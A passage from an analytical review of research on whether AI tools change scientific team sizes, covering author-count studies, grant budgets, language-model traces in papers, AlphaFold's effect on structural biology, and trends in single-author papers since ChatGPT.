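These averages are much higher than the five to seven authors that Hao and colleagues found, largely because of the sampling. Bianchini and colleagues sampled scientists, so papers with more authors were more likely to be included. If one paper has two authors and another has ten, the average paper has six, but the average team size reported by all twelve people is 8.7. Bianchini and colleagues' figures are therefore best compared with one another, not with Hao and colleagues' figures.

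The last two rows of the table show the opposite result. Compared with papers by similar scientists who never used AI, AI papers had 1.26 fewer authors, a difference of 10%. Both comparisons come from the same study and use the same definition of an AI paper.

The first and third rows explain the reversal. Even on papers without AI, the AI users had about two fewer co-authors than the non-users, which is a clear case of selection. AI then added about one co-author, which left them about one short of the non-users. The arithmetic is rough because the two samples differ, and scientists with no other paper in the year they first used AI appear only in the matched pairs. But it gives roughly the observed gap. Someone who saw only the last two rows might conclude that AI had removed an author, although the same scientists had gained one.

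A little over half of the scientists in the matched pairs went on to publish another AI paper. In a further comparison, those who did had smaller teams on their first AI paper (10.74 authors against 11.37) but about the same number of computer scientists. Bianchini and colleagues suggest that having too many computer scientists on the first paper may discourage further use of AI, because the other scientists come to depend on skills they never learn themselves.

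### Proposals and their budgets

Unlike the author list of a finished paper, a budget shows whom researchers want to pay. Hosseinioun, Uzzi and Fosse (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Science*, examined funded and rejected research proposals submitted to a large international funding agency. They used keywords and a language model to find the proposals that involved AI and to record what the AI was for. They then linked each proposal to its budget, team and later publications.

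Proposals with AI had larger teams, put more of their resources into people and covered a wider range of tasks. Their scientific results were only modestly better in the short run, and most of the improvement came at the top of the range. Hosseinioun and colleagues interpret this as a reorganisation of research rather than an immediate gain in efficiency. They see room for productivity gains later because the work that expanded was mainly coming up with ideas and running experiments, and language models are getting better at helping with both.

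The salary spending makes it hard to dismiss the larger teams as gift authorship, since adding a name to a paper costs nothing. Including rejected proposals also rules out the explanation that the agency preferred to fund AI projects with big teams.

But a proposal lists only the team that applicants plan to hire. They may add a machine learning specialist to convince reviewers that the team can do the work, and a rejected project may never employ anyone. Applicants are also asking for new money, so they are more like the lab in Fourie's model that can raise its spending, where cheaper research leads to more hiring, than the lab on a fixed grant.

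### Traces of language models

After ChatGPT was released, titles and abstracts became a much worse guide to whether a paper used AI. Someone who has a chatbot rewrite the introduction has no reason to mention it in the abstract. Some researchers therefore look for traces of AI in the text.

In *Smaller, Younger, and More Visible?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated how much of each of 144,930 papers a language model had substantially modified, beyond corrections to spelling and grammar. The PLoS family of journals and the Nature Portfolio published the papers between 2020 and 2025. The estimates, scored from 0 to 1, come from a method by Liang and colleagues that compares how often certain words occur in human-written and machine-written text.

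The score is an imperfect measure of AI use. Even papers from before ChatGPT scored above zero, and Zhang and colleagues warn that the score may also reflect the authors' command of English, professional editing or the writing conventions of a field. It also covers only writing, so a statistician who had a model write all the code but wrote the paper unaided would score close to zero.

For some comparisons, Zhang and colleagues divided papers into high and low scorers. They set the dividing line so that 95% of papers from before ChatGPT fell below it, at 0.092 for the PLoS journals and 0.026 for the Nature Portfolio. About 5% of papers would therefore score above the line even if nobody had used ChatGPT. After its release, 24% of PLoS papers and 11% of Nature Portfolio papers did. If the error rate stayed the same, up to a fifth of the high-scoring PLoS papers and up to nearly half of the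 high-scoring Nature Portfolio papers could be false positives, which alone would weaken any result for the Nature Portfolio.

Among PLoS papers published after ChatGPT's release, the expected number of authors was 21% lower at a score of 1 than at a score of 0. Most papers have low scores, however, and the expected number was only about 2% lower at the dividing line of 0.092 than at 0. In the Nature Portfolio the estimate was 38% lower, but its margin of error runs from roughly 65% lower to 9% higher.

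In a second analysis, which gives a better idea of the typical difference, Zhang and colleagues paired each high-scoring paper with a low-scoring one from the same journal and field whose first and last authors had similar records. The high-scoring PLoS papers had 5.81 authors on average and their matches had 6.07, or about one fewer author for every four papers. The gap in the Nature Portfolio was the same size (8.50 against 8.76), but it could be due to chance because there were only 1,581 pairs, compared with about 11,900 for PLoS.

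Both analyses take into account the size of the first and last authors' recent teams, so a habit of working in small teams is unlikely to explain the whole result. Working in a small team could still lead people to use AI, since three people with a deadline and no colleague to polish the prose have more reason to ask a chatbot than ten people do. Zhang and colleagues say that their findings are not evidence that AI replaces collaborators. Their sample also excludes single-author papers, so it misses any team that shrank from two people to one.

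### Authors who write in a second language

In *Changes in Manuscript Length, Research Team Size, and International Collaboration*, Ben-Zion, Cohen and Davidovitch (2026) asked whether author lists had changed more for researchers who write in a second language. They examined all 109,393 research articles published in *PLOS ONE* between 2019 and 2025 that were available in November 2025, but did not try to detect AI use. They had no data on researchers' first languages, so they counted first authors as native English speakers if they worked at an institution in the United States, the United Kingdom, Ireland, Canada, Australia or New Zealand. This group therefore includes non-native speakers who work in those countries, such as a Chinese postdoc in Boston.

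In 2022, papers averaged 6.54 authors if the first author was outside the English-speaking countries and 6.61 if the first author was in one of them. By 2025, the first average had fallen 7.3% to 6.06, while the second was again 6.61. Ben-Zion and colleagues suggest that researchers may now use language models for the drafting and editing that English-speaking co-authors used to do. In support, they report that among papers with first authors outside the English-speaking countries, the share with at least one co-author in those countries fell from 17.8% in 2019 to 12.2% in 2025.

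That fall is too small to account for much of the change in team size. The study's odds ratios imply that the share fell by about four percentage points, from about 16.5% in 2022, by 2025. If lost English-speaking partnerships explained the whole decline of 0.48 authors per paper, each lost partnership would have had to remove about eleven people. Most of the missing co-authors probably worked in non-English-speaking countries. Some may have been the best English speakers on their teams, but the data cannot show that.

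The mix of papers also changed. Within the group from non-English-speaking countries, papers with first authors in Asia rose from 5,452 to 8,273, while those with first authors in Europe fell from 3,293 to 2,511. The team-size analysis does not adjust for region or field, so changes in the mix may explain part of the decline, but they are unlikely to explain all of it. Asia's share of the group's papers rose from 51% to 65%. For that alone to lower the average by 0.48, Asian teams would need to have 3.3 fewer authors than the rest, a very large gap when the average is about six.

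Politics is another possible cause, since cooperation between American and Chinese scientists has declined. Ben-Zion and colleagues reply that partnerships with English-speaking countries became less common among authors in Europe, Africa and Latin America as well as Asia. Language models alone don't easily explain why native speakers' team sizes stayed stable. A model that writes code and runs routine statistics saves as much work for native speakers as for non-native speakers, so general labour saving should have shortened both groups' author lists.

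This study and the one by Zhang and colleagues are not independent evidence. *PLOS ONE* is a PLoS journal that published about 77,700 research articles from 2020 to 2024, so most of the roughly 104,000 PLoS papers that Zhang and colleagues analysed must have come from it.

### Preprints about AI

Researchers who study AI are probably among the heaviest users of language models, and their author lists have grown. Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, counted authors on about 127,000 papers from arXiv's artificial intelligence category. The average rose from 4.38 in 2021 to 5.55 in 2025. It rose over the same period from 3.84 to 4.77 on papers written entirely by academics, and from 4.63 to 7.73 on papers written entirely by people in industry.

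These papers are about AI, but their authors may not have used it as a tool, and the study has no comparison group. Still, if language models are saving labour in this field, something else is outweighing the effect on author lists. Maganur and Kejriwal point to the growing complexity of AI research and the resources that large models require. The trend also has no visible break. The average rose by 0.26 authors between 2021 and 2022, before most people had access to ChatGPT, and by 0.23 to 0.34 in each following year.

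### The results together

| Study | Tool | Comparison | Authors when AI is present | Size of difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hao and colleagues | Mainly machine learning and deep learning | AI papers and all others in six sciences | Fewer | 5.57 against 6.90 (−19%) |
| Bianchini and colleagues | Machine learning and deep learning | Same scientist, same year | More | 11.65 against 10.73 (+9%) |
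| Bianchini and colleagues | Machine learning and deep learning | AI users and matched non-users | Fewer | 11.40 against 12.66 (−10%) |
| Hosseinioun and colleagues | AI of any kind | Grant proposals with and without AI | More | Larger planned teams, more resources for people |
| Zhang and colleagues | Language models, inferred from the text | Matched PLoS papers with high and low scores | Fewer | 5.81 against 6.07 (−4%) |
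| Zhang and colleagues | Language models, inferred from the text | Matched Nature Portfolio papers | Unclear | 8.50 against 8.76 (−3%, may be chance) |
| Ben-Zion and colleagues | Language models, no measure of use | *PLOS ONE* in 2025 and 2022, first authors outside English-speaking countries | Fewer | 6.06 against 6.54 (−7%) |
| Ben-Zion and colleagues | Language models, no measure of use | *PLOS ONE* in 2025 and 2022, first authors in English-speaking countries | No change | 6.61 in both years |
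| Maganur and Kejriwal | Language models, no measure of use | AI preprints in 2025 and 2021 | More | 5.55 against 4.38 (+27%) |

### Why the signs differ

Selection has the most direct support of the possible explanations, because Bianchini and colleagues found AI use associated with both larger and smaller teams in one dataset, depending on whether they compared AI users with themselves or with other people. If the AI users in the 41 million papers also tended to work in small teams, the 19% gap that Hao and colleagues found could arise even if AI had added a co-author to every paper. No one has repeated the 41-million-paper analysis by comparing each scientist with themselves, so how much of the gap would remain is unknown.

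Comparing a scientist's AI papers with their other papers has its own weakness, because the papers come from different projects. Suppose a team of twelve uses deep learning to read 100,000 scans, which would otherwise have taken thirty people. If one member's other paper that year has eleven authors, AI appears to add one author, even though it saved a great deal of labour. The comparison measures how the size of a scientist's teams differs with AI, not how many people a given project needs.

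Differences between broad fields explain less of the gap in author numbers than they might seem to. Bianchini and colleagues matched AI users with non-users in the same field, and Zhang and colleagues adjusted for both field and journal. Both found fewer authors on AI papers, although the Nature Portfolio result was uncertain. But a field such as medicine includes both clinical trials with dozens of staff and computational studies by three people. None of these studies separates papers based on newly collected data from papers based on existing data, and this distinction could greatly affect the result of Hao and colleagues.

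Whether planned team sizes match the number of authors on finished papers remains untested. A planned team might lose members if the grant is smaller than hoped, or an AI agent might take over a job budgeted for a postdoc. Hosseinioun and colleagues linked proposals to the resulting publications, so their data could in principle show whether AI projects that planned larger teams also published papers with more authors.

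The most appealing explanation for the difference between older and newer studies is the type of tool. Machine learning and deep learning often required a specialist, whereas chatbots do not. In a 2023 *Nature* survey that Bianchini and colleagues cite, 80% of scientists who had tried AI said a lack of skills or skilled researchers kept them from using it more. Bianchini and Coroama (2026), in *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work*, add that a language model can help at many stages of research, while earlier AI was typically developed for one task.

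This explanation fits the extra computer scientist before 2020 and the slightly shorter author lists after 2022, but the older tools are not always associated with larger teams. Hao and colleagues studied mainly those tools and found fewer authors, as did Bianchini and colleagues when they compared AI users with non-users. In the table, whether AI use is associated with more or fewer authors depends at least as much on the comparison as on the tool.

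Testing the explanation would require comparing the same scientists' papers with and without a language model, as Bianchini and colleagues did for the earlier tools. Zhang and colleagues come closest by adjusting for authors' past team sizes, but they still compare different people. Errors in text detection would also distort the results more when comparing a scientist's own papers. Each scientist has only a few papers, and many authors now use a chatbot for at least some of their writing, so a paper with a low detection score may still come from a scientist who used a model for work that doesn't show in the text.

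Studies that compare years have a different problem, because they attribute to language models whatever else changed after 2022. A time-series model can reduce this problem by estimating the existing trend and whether its level or slope changed at a given date. In *Does GenAI Rewrite How We Write?*, Qi, Cao and colleagues (2025) fitted such a model to the number of submissions to four preprint servers, allowing for breaks at the releases of GPT-3 and ChatGPT and including a separate term for the pandemic. The same approach would suit the *PLOS ONE* data, where Ben-Zion and colleagues tested the change in team size by comparing 2022 with 2025. It would still need a comparison group, since a break in late 2022 could have other causes.

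## AlphaFold: what happened when AI learned one research task

AlphaFold is a clearer test of AI's effect than comparisons of users with non-users, because it reduced the work needed for one task across a whole field almost at once.

The task was finding a protein's shape, which largely determines what the protein does in the cell. A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids that folds up into that shape. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply from DNA, but finding the shape by experiment takes much longer. A team has to copy the gene, get host cells to make the protein, and purify enough of it to study. In X-ray crystallography, the most common method, the team then grows the protein into a crystal, fires X-rays at it in a specialised facility, and works out the shape from the pattern of scattered rays. In cryo-electron microscopy, which needs no crystal,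 the team freezes many copies of the protein in a thin film of ice, photographs them and combines the images.

Determining one protein's structure by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 to $300,000, according to *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* (Mohnen and Gans, 2026). Most attempts fail. Even the Protein Structure Initiative, which streamlined the process and ran from 2000 to 2017, deposited structures for fewer than 3% of the proteins it chose. In about fifty years, researchers published structures for around 130,000 proteins, less than 0.1% of those known.

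Since 1994, a contest called CASP has tested programs that predict shapes from the amino acid sequence alone. Its organisers score predictions out of 100 and treat 90 as equal to an experiment. Until 2016 the winners rarely averaged more than 40. AlphaFold averaged nearly 60 in 2018, and its successor, AlphaFold2, nearly 90 in 2020, which astonished the field. In July 2021 DeepMind released the code and put 365,000 predicted structures in a free database, including almost every human protein. A year later the database held more than 200 million. ("AlphaFold" below means AlphaFold2 unless the text says otherwise.)

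### Experiments after the release

If AlphaFold's predictions could replace experiments, the number of experiments should have fallen. In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) looked for this fall using the Protein Data Bank, the public archive where researchers must deposit a structure before they can publish it. They counted structures deposited between 2017 and March 2024, leaving out batches of near-identical structures from the same team, proteins from the Covid-19 virus and molecules other than proteins, which left 61,638. Their data ran to March 2025, but they excluded the last twelve months because teams can keep a deposit private for up to a year, so those counts would have been too low.

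The number of structures deposited per quarter did not fall after July 2021 and may have risen slightly. The number of papers reporting new structures also held steady, both overall and in *Cell*, *Nature* and *Science*.

On average, experimenters have moved only slightly towards the proteins that AlphaFold predicts with less confidence. AlphaFold gives each prediction a confidence score out of 100, and the average score of the proteins that people still solved fell by about one point, against a standard deviation of more than ten. However, Hill and Stein cite a study by Qian (2026), which found that within narrow classes of protein, researchers did move away from the best-predicted ones. The software may therefore be replacing some experiments within these classes, even though the average for the whole field has barely changed.

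Mohnen and Gans found that AlphaFold increased experimental work. They compared about 530,000 proteins by how much of each one AlphaFold predicts with high confidence. After AlphaFold's release, deposits of experimental structures rose by 41% for a protein with full high-confidence coverage relative to one with none, and further deposits for proteins that already had a structure rose by 64%. Many of the additional structures showed a protein in a different shape or attached to another molecule, which the predictions do not supply. The number of proteins solved for the first time did not increase.

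Researchers who build on AlphaFold also deposit structures at a rate 45% to 49% higher than the baseline for structural biology, according to a report for the Innovation Growth Lab (Ampudia Vicente and Richardson, 2025). The total could still look flat because users were a minority. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, linked 20.5% of the structures deposited in 2024 to papers that cite AlphaFold. If the tool caused the whole difference between users and others, it added roughly 7% to that year's deposits, which quarterly variation in the series could easily hide.

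These studies disagree about where the additional effort went. Sun and colleagues measured the share of projects aimed at proteins unlike any solved before. That share had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year but stopped falling after AlphaFold's release, mainly among papers that cite AlphaFold and proteins it predicts confidently. Mohnen and Gans found that new entries became more similar to what was already known. Neither group found that experiments had declined.

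### Predictions as starting models

AlphaFold also made some experiments easier. In crystallography, calculating a protein's shape requires both the strength of the scattered X-rays and their phases, meaning where each wave is in its cycle, but the detector records only the strength. Researchers usually solve this problem with molecular replacement. They use the known structure of a similar protein to estimate the missing phases, then correct the model until it fits their own measurements. Researchers used this method for almost 90% of the crystal structures in Hill and Stein's sample.

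Molecular replacement solves a protein's crystal structure from a starting model, which can be the solved structure of a related protein or a predicted structure. As a rule of thumb, a related protein should share at least 30% of the amino acid sequence. Before AlphaFold, researchers used the method just under half of the time for proteins with no measurable similarity to a solved one, compared with about 90% of the time for proteins with close relatives. After AlphaFold's public release in July 2021, use rose by 21 percentage points among proteins with no similarity and by only five to seven among those with close relatives, where there was little room to grow. By early 2024, among crystal structures solved by molecular replacement with a named starting model, more than half of those without a relative had started from an AlphaFold prediction, compared with about 10% of those with one.

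The timing makes causes other than AlphaFold unlikely. This is a fairly pure case of complementarity, since the prediction makes a crystallographer's measurements easier to interpret. But the largest gains were limited to structures that lacked a relative, which were only 13% of the sample.

### Research on proteins that no one had solved

Most biologists use structures that other people have solved. Andrea Pauli's group, for example, knew that a protein on the surface of zebrafish eggs was essential for fertilisation but not how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold predicted the shape of a sperm protein whose structure no one had solved, which led the group to propose that this protein and two others recognise the egg together. Further experiments supported the idea. AlphaFold did a structural biologist's task in this case without replacing one. In Kellogg Insight's *What Happens When AI Transforms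 a Specialized Field Overnight?* (2026), Hill says that without a prediction, researchers who rely on other people's structures would have had to wait for someone else to make the breakthrough.

Hill and Stein tested whether this happened widely. They used SwissProt, a list of important proteins whose curators link papers to each entry. About 8% of the proteins already had an experimental structure in July 2021, so a prediction added little for researchers studying them. The other 92% had none. Comparing how research on the two groups changed gives an estimate of AlphaFold's effect, provided that research on both would otherwise have grown at the same rate. It did grow at similar rates from 2017 to 2020, which supports that assumption. Hill and Stein left out papers that report structures.

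| | Solved before AlphaFold | Unsolved before AlphaFold |
|---|---|---|
| Number of proteins | 43,855 | 502,791 |
| Papers per protein, 2017–2020 | 4.83 | 0.55 |
| Change in papers per year, 2022–2024 against 2017–2021 | −39% | −29% |

The number of listed papers fell in both groups (last row, calculated from Hill and Stein's estimates), probably in large part because curators take years to catch up with the literature. It fell less for unsolved proteins, which had 16% more papers than if they had followed the same trend as solved ones. Two other ways of dividing papers among proteins give 22% and 25%, and by 2024 the gap was 35% to 40%. If a protein also counts as solved when researchers had solved one at least 30% similar, the gap is 7% to 17%.

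Because the effect is relative, it could reflect more research overall or the same researchers moving from one set of proteins to another. Only the first would be a scale effect, and Sun and colleagues offer some evidence of it. They used a language model to identify papers that draw on protein structures, and found that these papers' share of the literature on genes grew by 0.10 percentage points a year before AlphaFold and by 0.46 afterwards.

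The size of the effect is also open to doubt. If AlphaFold raised research on unsolved proteins by 35%, about a quarter of the 2024 papers on them would not exist without it. Yet only about 2% of protein papers that year cited any of the three papers that users of the database should cite. Researchers probably under-report their use of AlphaFold, as Hill and Stein suggest, but under-reporting would have to be very widespread to explain the gap. The direction of the effect looks sound, because papers on unsolved proteins cited AlphaFold about 50% more often than papers on solved ones.

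Drug development has not followed so far. An early step towards a drug is to test whether small molecules bind to a protein, and Hill and Stein counted such tests in ChEMBL, a public database. They found no significant shift towards the unsolved proteins. They estimated a 2% rise, with a margin of error from a fall of about 22% to a rise of about 34%, so the study could have missed an effect as large as the one on basic research. ChEMBL also lacks the many tests that companies never publish.

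Hill and Stein's preferred explanation is that a company needs to know not only a protein's shape but also what the protein does and whether it matters in a disease, which takes years of work with cells and animals to find out. AlphaFold made the shapes nearly free, while demand for this other work stayed the same or rose, as the models of bottlenecks would predict.

### Output, careers and collaborators

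Yu (2026), in *The Impacts of AI at Scale*, compared structural biologists with life scientists in other fields, before and after AlphaFold. The number of papers the structural biologists published did not change, but citations to their new projects rose by 10% and their papers in high-impact journals by 4%. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson looked only at researchers and laboratories building on AlphaFold, and found small increases in publication rates of 2.5% and 5.1%. Researchers who built on other recent advances in the field had similar gains.

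Yu also found that the citation gap between highly cited and less-cited researchers widened. Highly cited scientists were twice as likely to successfully integrate AlphaFold into their research, even though the tool was free.

Universities show a different pattern. *AI-qualizing Science* (Divakaruni, Bares and Phalippou, 2025) divides 500 universities into four groups by their share of papers in 17 top journals. In structural biology, the 364 universities in the bottom group raised their share of these papers from about 24% to 30% by 2023, while the leading universities' share fell. Both findings could be true, since gains by a star scientist at a lower-ranked university would count towards both. But most of the shift came in the two years after the first AlphaFold won the 2018 contest, before there was a free database or a program accurate enough to stand in for experiments, so AlphaFold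 seems unlikely to have caused that part.

Yu's most worrying result for junior researchers is that papers on protein structures had lead authors with more years of experience, on average, after AlphaFold. Solving a structure can take years and could establish a doctoral student's reputation. If a prediction now supplies much of the answer, there may be fewer such projects for students to lead. The average would also rise if experienced biologists from neighbouring fields began to publish structures, or if fewer students joined the field for other reasons. The average alone isn't enough to distinguish these explanations, but this is the strongest hint of displacement among the AlphaFold studies.

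Life-science publications from 2019 to 2025 that relate to AlphaFold have a median of six authors, compared with five for the rest, and are less likely to have only one or two. The comparison doesn't adjust for other differences between the papers, and it counts papers that only cite AlphaFold as related to it, so it can't show that the tool made teams larger.

AlphaFold appears to have added very few collaborators to the groups that used it. *The Role of AI in Facilitating Interdisciplinary Collaboration* (Zhao, Wei and colleagues, 2025) made a before-and-after comparison of 692 heads of structural biology groups who published work using AlphaFold after 2020 and 2,822 who did not. The average number of collaborators rose by about one for both adopters and non-adopters, from 9.4 to 10.5 and from 13.5 to 14.6 respectively.

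Zhao and colleagues mainly studied whether adopters brought in computer scientists. Adopters did, but the share of computer scientists among their collaborators rose by only 0.48 percentage points more than for non-adopters. Collaboration with other disciplines did not measurably change. In absolute terms, adopters went from almost no computer scientists to about one for every eleven group heads. The effect weakened from 2022 to 2024, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to simpler versions of the software that biologists could run on their own. They count people as adopters only if they named AlphaFold in a title, abstract or keyword, so a crystallographer who used a prediction as a routine starting model would count as a non-adopter, which probably makes the measured effect too small.

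In Bianchini and colleagues' study of earlier AI, scientists who used machine learning gained almost one computer scientist per paper, but many of them had to build or adapt a model. AlphaFold's database gave biologists ready-made structure predictions that they could look up without a specialist.

### Substitution that the data could miss

Hill and Stein conclude that AlphaFold has complemented experimental work and displaced little of it so far. This conclusion could be too optimistic for several reasons.

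Delay is one reason that a flat line in deposits to early 2024 is weak evidence about what laboratories chose to begin after 2021. Hill and Stein point out that more than 60% of the deposits near the end of their sample used data collected after AlphaFold's release, which they take as a sign that researchers are still starting new experiments. But researchers collect data late in a project. A team that X-rayed a crystal in 2022 may have spent the previous three years trying to grow it, on a grant awarded before AlphaFold2 was announced. Grants, equipment and doctoral projects all commit people for years.

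The deposit count also has no comparison group. If cryo-electron microscopy was making structures easier to solve, deposits might have grown without AlphaFold, and a flat count could mean that AlphaFold reduced experiments. Mohnen and Gans's results are evidence against this, since the proteins with the best predictions drew more experiments than the others.

Counting structures also doesn't measure the hours spent on them. Suppose a team of four still deposits three structures a year but now spends two months less on each calculation. By the definition used here, AlphaFold has saved labour even though the number of structures is unchanged. The team might have spent the saved time on harder proteins. Sun and colleagues found that structures from papers citing AlphaFold started from poorer raw data, a sign of difficult targets, and were no worse than others once they adjusted for this. That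 is consistent with researchers using the saved time to work on harder proteins, but no study has measured staff or working hours per structure.

Hill and Stein acknowledge that experts, many of them with permanent posts, may keep doing the experiments they trained for even when these add little. But they note that leading journals still publish the results. This is some reassurance, although the referees for those journals are often structural biologists too.

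The need for confirmation better explains why experiments continue. Hill and Stein cite a comparison of about a hundred predicted and experimental structures, which found that roughly 10% of the amino acids AlphaFold placed "very confidently" were meaningfully out of position. AlphaFold also tends to show a protein in its default state, while a drug designer wants to see it with a drug attached. On this view, the software automated a first draft of the structure, and people still work out how the structure changes with circumstances. That work may also be automated. AlphaFold 3, which predicts how proteins bind to other molecules, came out in May 2024, two months after Hill and Stein's deposit series ends.

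### Tools that take on many tasks

AlphaFold was an unusually favourable case for augmentation because it took over one task and left people to do all the others, such as choosing the protein, making it, running the experiments and working out what its shape meant. Fourie's model predicts that teams grow at this stage, when AI does a small share of the work cheaply.

An AI agent that chose the protein, planned the experiments, processed the measurements and drafted the paper would leave researchers far fewer tasks that easier prediction could make more valuable, especially in groups that only analyse other people's data. AlphaFold is therefore a better guide to AI's effects on laboratories than on computational groups.

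A lack of trust might slow such a change. AlphaFold learned from five decades of public protein structures, and it labels each part of a prediction with a confidence score that experimenters can test. Few research tasks have as much data or as clear a standard of success. Where an agent's errors are harder to spot, checking its work could take up much of the time it saves.

DeepMind has moved away from the approach behind AlphaFold. Scientific American reported in 2026, citing the *Financial Times*, that the company had dissolved the dedicated AlphaFold team. According to The Next Web, the company is moving from having one team per problem to building systems, based on its Gemini language models, that assist scientists and automate parts of research.

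The groups that competed against AlphaFold may be the closest precedent for people whose main task AI learns to do. They had built their laboratories around predicting protein shapes, and in 2018 AlphaFold, a newcomer, beat them at it. In *Responding to Advances in AI*, Cavalli found that laboratory heads with broad expertise responded by shrinking their groups, while specialists expanded theirs and hired more computer scientists. Both were reacting to a rival's success three years before AlphaFold's free database was released, so some may have been trying to catch up, which a laboratory that only uses the tool cannot do.

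## Single-author papers since ChatGPT

The average number of authors per paper can hide a rise in single-author papers if papers with many authors also become more common. Suppose a field publishes ten papers in a year, of which one has a single author, eight have five and one has ten. The average is 5.1. The next year, two papers have a single author, six have five and two have ten. The number of single-author papers has doubled, but the average has risen to 5.2, because replacing a five-author paper with a ten-author paper adds five authors, while replacing one with a single-author paper removes only four.

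The average number of authors on arXiv's AI preprints rose every year from 2021 to 2025, yet Alsudais found that the share of single-author papers in computer science as a whole rose by 0.9 percentage points in 2025. Brand (2026) found in *Where is the acceleration of science?* that research output per author on arXiv had increased since November 2022, mostly because groups of co-authors had grown.

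Matsui therefore examined solo papers separately. Of the two views Matsui compared, substitution predicts a rising share of solo papers, while acceleration predicts longer author lists among papers with many authors, which Matsui did not study.

A solo paper is easier to interpret than an author list that has lost a name, because it credits no co-author. But the share of solo papers misses most of the ways AI could save labour. For example, it does not change if the lab of six publishes with five authors after its program replaces the image analyst. Solo authors also do not always work alone. Fourie (2026) points out in *AI and the research assistant* that an economist who publishes alone may have had several assistants, named only in the acknowledgements.

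### The change of trend in 2022

Matsui used a June 2026 copy of OpenAlex with more than 300 million works published between 1990 and 2025, sorted into 26 fields. About 126 million count as peer-reviewed. OpenAlex does not fully record which papers were peer-reviewed, so the main analysis covers journal and conference articles. It excludes three sources with unreliable records, including a journal about butterflies and moths that OpenAlex had spread across all 26 fields. Matsui repeated the analysis for preprints, for a stricter list of established journals, and for journals and preprints together.

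Matsui calculated the share of papers with one author for each month from January 2018 to December 2024, then fitted one straight line to the months before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and another to the later months. The trend break, which is the second slope minus the first, was +1.7 percentage points a year across all fields, with a margin of error from 1.1 to 2.3. The monthly analysis leaves out 2025 because OpenAlex adds many papers late.

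A positive break can mean that the share of solo papers is still falling, but more slowly. For example, if the share was falling by two points a year and now falls by half a point, the break is +1.5. Matsui compared 2018–2021 with 2022–2025 in each of 26 fields and found a positive break in 23, but the share rose after 2022 in only 11. That is still unusual, since the same test at earlier dates never found a rising share in more than three fields.

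In journals and conferences, the decline in the share of single-author papers largely stopped after 2022 but did not reverse. The share fell by 7.2 percentage points between 2018 and 2022, including 2.9 points in 2022 alone. It then rose by 0.1 points in 2023 and fell by 0.6 in 2024 and 0.3 in 2025.

The size of the break varied by field:

| Field | Trend break, percentage points a year |
|---|---|
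| Engineering | +2.5 |
| Business, management and accounting | +1.9 |
| Mathematics, decision sciences, psychology, computer science | about +1.7 each |
| Physics and astronomy | 0.0 |
| Chemistry | −0.1 |
| Arts and humanities | −0.5 |

Matsui interprets this order as a sign that language models are replacing co-authors. Co-authors in computer science and psychology often write, code or analyse data, which language models can do, while co-authors in chemistry may run instruments. Computer science and psychology are also organised around large, grant-funded groups, so a tradition of teamwork did not prevent the change. In the arts and humanities, most people already worked alone, so there were few co-authors to replace.

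The ranking of fields is only suggestive. Matsui did not test it against a measure of how much of each field's work AI can do, because the available scores describe occupations and don't match OpenAlex's fields. A test on only 26 fields would also have had little statistical power. The top of the ranking is the least reliable part, because most of the change in engineering came from something other than people choosing to work alone.

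The timing of the break also fits poorly with an explanation based on ChatGPT. Journals take months or years to publish a paper, so most of the papers that appeared in early 2023 were written before ChatGPT's release. Matsui uses November 2022 as a common reference date, does not expect an immediate effect, and notes that the rebound was largest among preprints, which appear soonest. Excluding November 2022 to June 2023 lowers the estimated break to +1.4 and widens the margin of error so that it just includes zero.

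Matsui's results do not fit another possible explanation for the pattern, the end of the pandemic. Large teams wrote many of the papers about Covid-19, and the solo share could have recovered as they stopped. In that case, the fields that lost the most solo papers during the pandemic should have recovered the most afterwards, with medicine and immunology in the lead. Matsui found that the recoveries did not follow the losses in this way, and that medicine and immunology did not lead. In chemistry, the decline steepened during the pandemic and the solo share did not recover, while in mathematics the share rose strongly afterwards without having dipped.

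### The same authors or different ones

A field's share of single-author papers can also rise through a composition effect, for instance if economists who write alone publish more this year and those who write in teams publish fewer. Matsui tested for this by tracking authors instead of papers.

For each author who published in a given year, Matsui recorded whether at least one of their papers that year was a solo paper. Matsui then grouped authors by field, years since first publication, lifetime citations and lifetime output, and held the size of each group constant over time. This gives the probability that an author of a given kind publishes alone, unaffected by changes in the mix of fields or age groups.

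Before 2022 this probability fell by roughly 0.9 percentage points a year. The trend then improved by about 0.5 points a year in journals and conferences and by 0.95 among preprints. Matsui describes the result as a halt or reversal, but the probability would still be falling by about 0.4 points a year in journals and conferences, so "slowed" seems a better word for them.

In the test most directly relevant to substitution, Matsui repeated the calculation for authors who had no solo paper in their previous 14 active years, including those who had never written one. In journals and conferences, the break was +0.79 for this group and +0.50 for all authors. Habitual solo authors becoming more productive cannot explain the break in this group. In the stricter list of journals, however, the break was slightly smaller for this group (+0.26) than for all authors (+0.33).

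Authors who have never published alone include both newcomers, such as doctoral students with a first paper, and veterans of many collaborations. But among authors with no solo paper in their last two active years, Matsui found a break at every career stage, from those in their first two years to those with more than 26 years of experience.

The author-level result has two weaknesses. One is that the probability of writing at least one solo paper depends on how many papers a person writes. If each paper has a 5% chance of being a solo paper, someone who writes two a year has about a 10% chance of publishing alone at least once, and someone who writes three has about a 14% chance. Matsui's groups account for lifetime output but not for output in the year being measured. A language model that helped people write more papers of every kind would therefore raise the probability even if it replaced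 no co-authors.

The other concerns people with few publications. In journals and preprints combined, the break was +1.16 for authors with one to five career papers and only +0.21 for those with six to twenty. Matsui suggests that language models lower the fixed cost of producing a paper without a colleague. But OpenAlex assigns papers to people using software that it substantially revised in July 2023. If the software wrongly splits one scientist into two profiles, the smaller profile looks like a person with few papers, and if its only paper is a solo one, like a person who always works alone.

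The author-level test also changes the order of the fields. Engineering had the largest break in the share of single-author papers, but the probability of a given author publishing alone did not rise, so the increase in the share came from a changed mix of authors, subfields or journals. The estimates for mathematics were close to zero among preprints and established journals, while those for economics, psychology and computer science were clearly positive.

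### What people write when they write alone

If solo authors were now doing alone what they used to do with colleagues, their solo papers should resemble their earlier joint work. Matsui tested this on 636,454 papers with SPECTER2, a program that represents each paper as 768 numbers, with similar numbers for papers on similar subjects. Because the subjects of all papers have shifted since 2022, Matsui measured the shift in solo papers and subtracted the shift in team papers.

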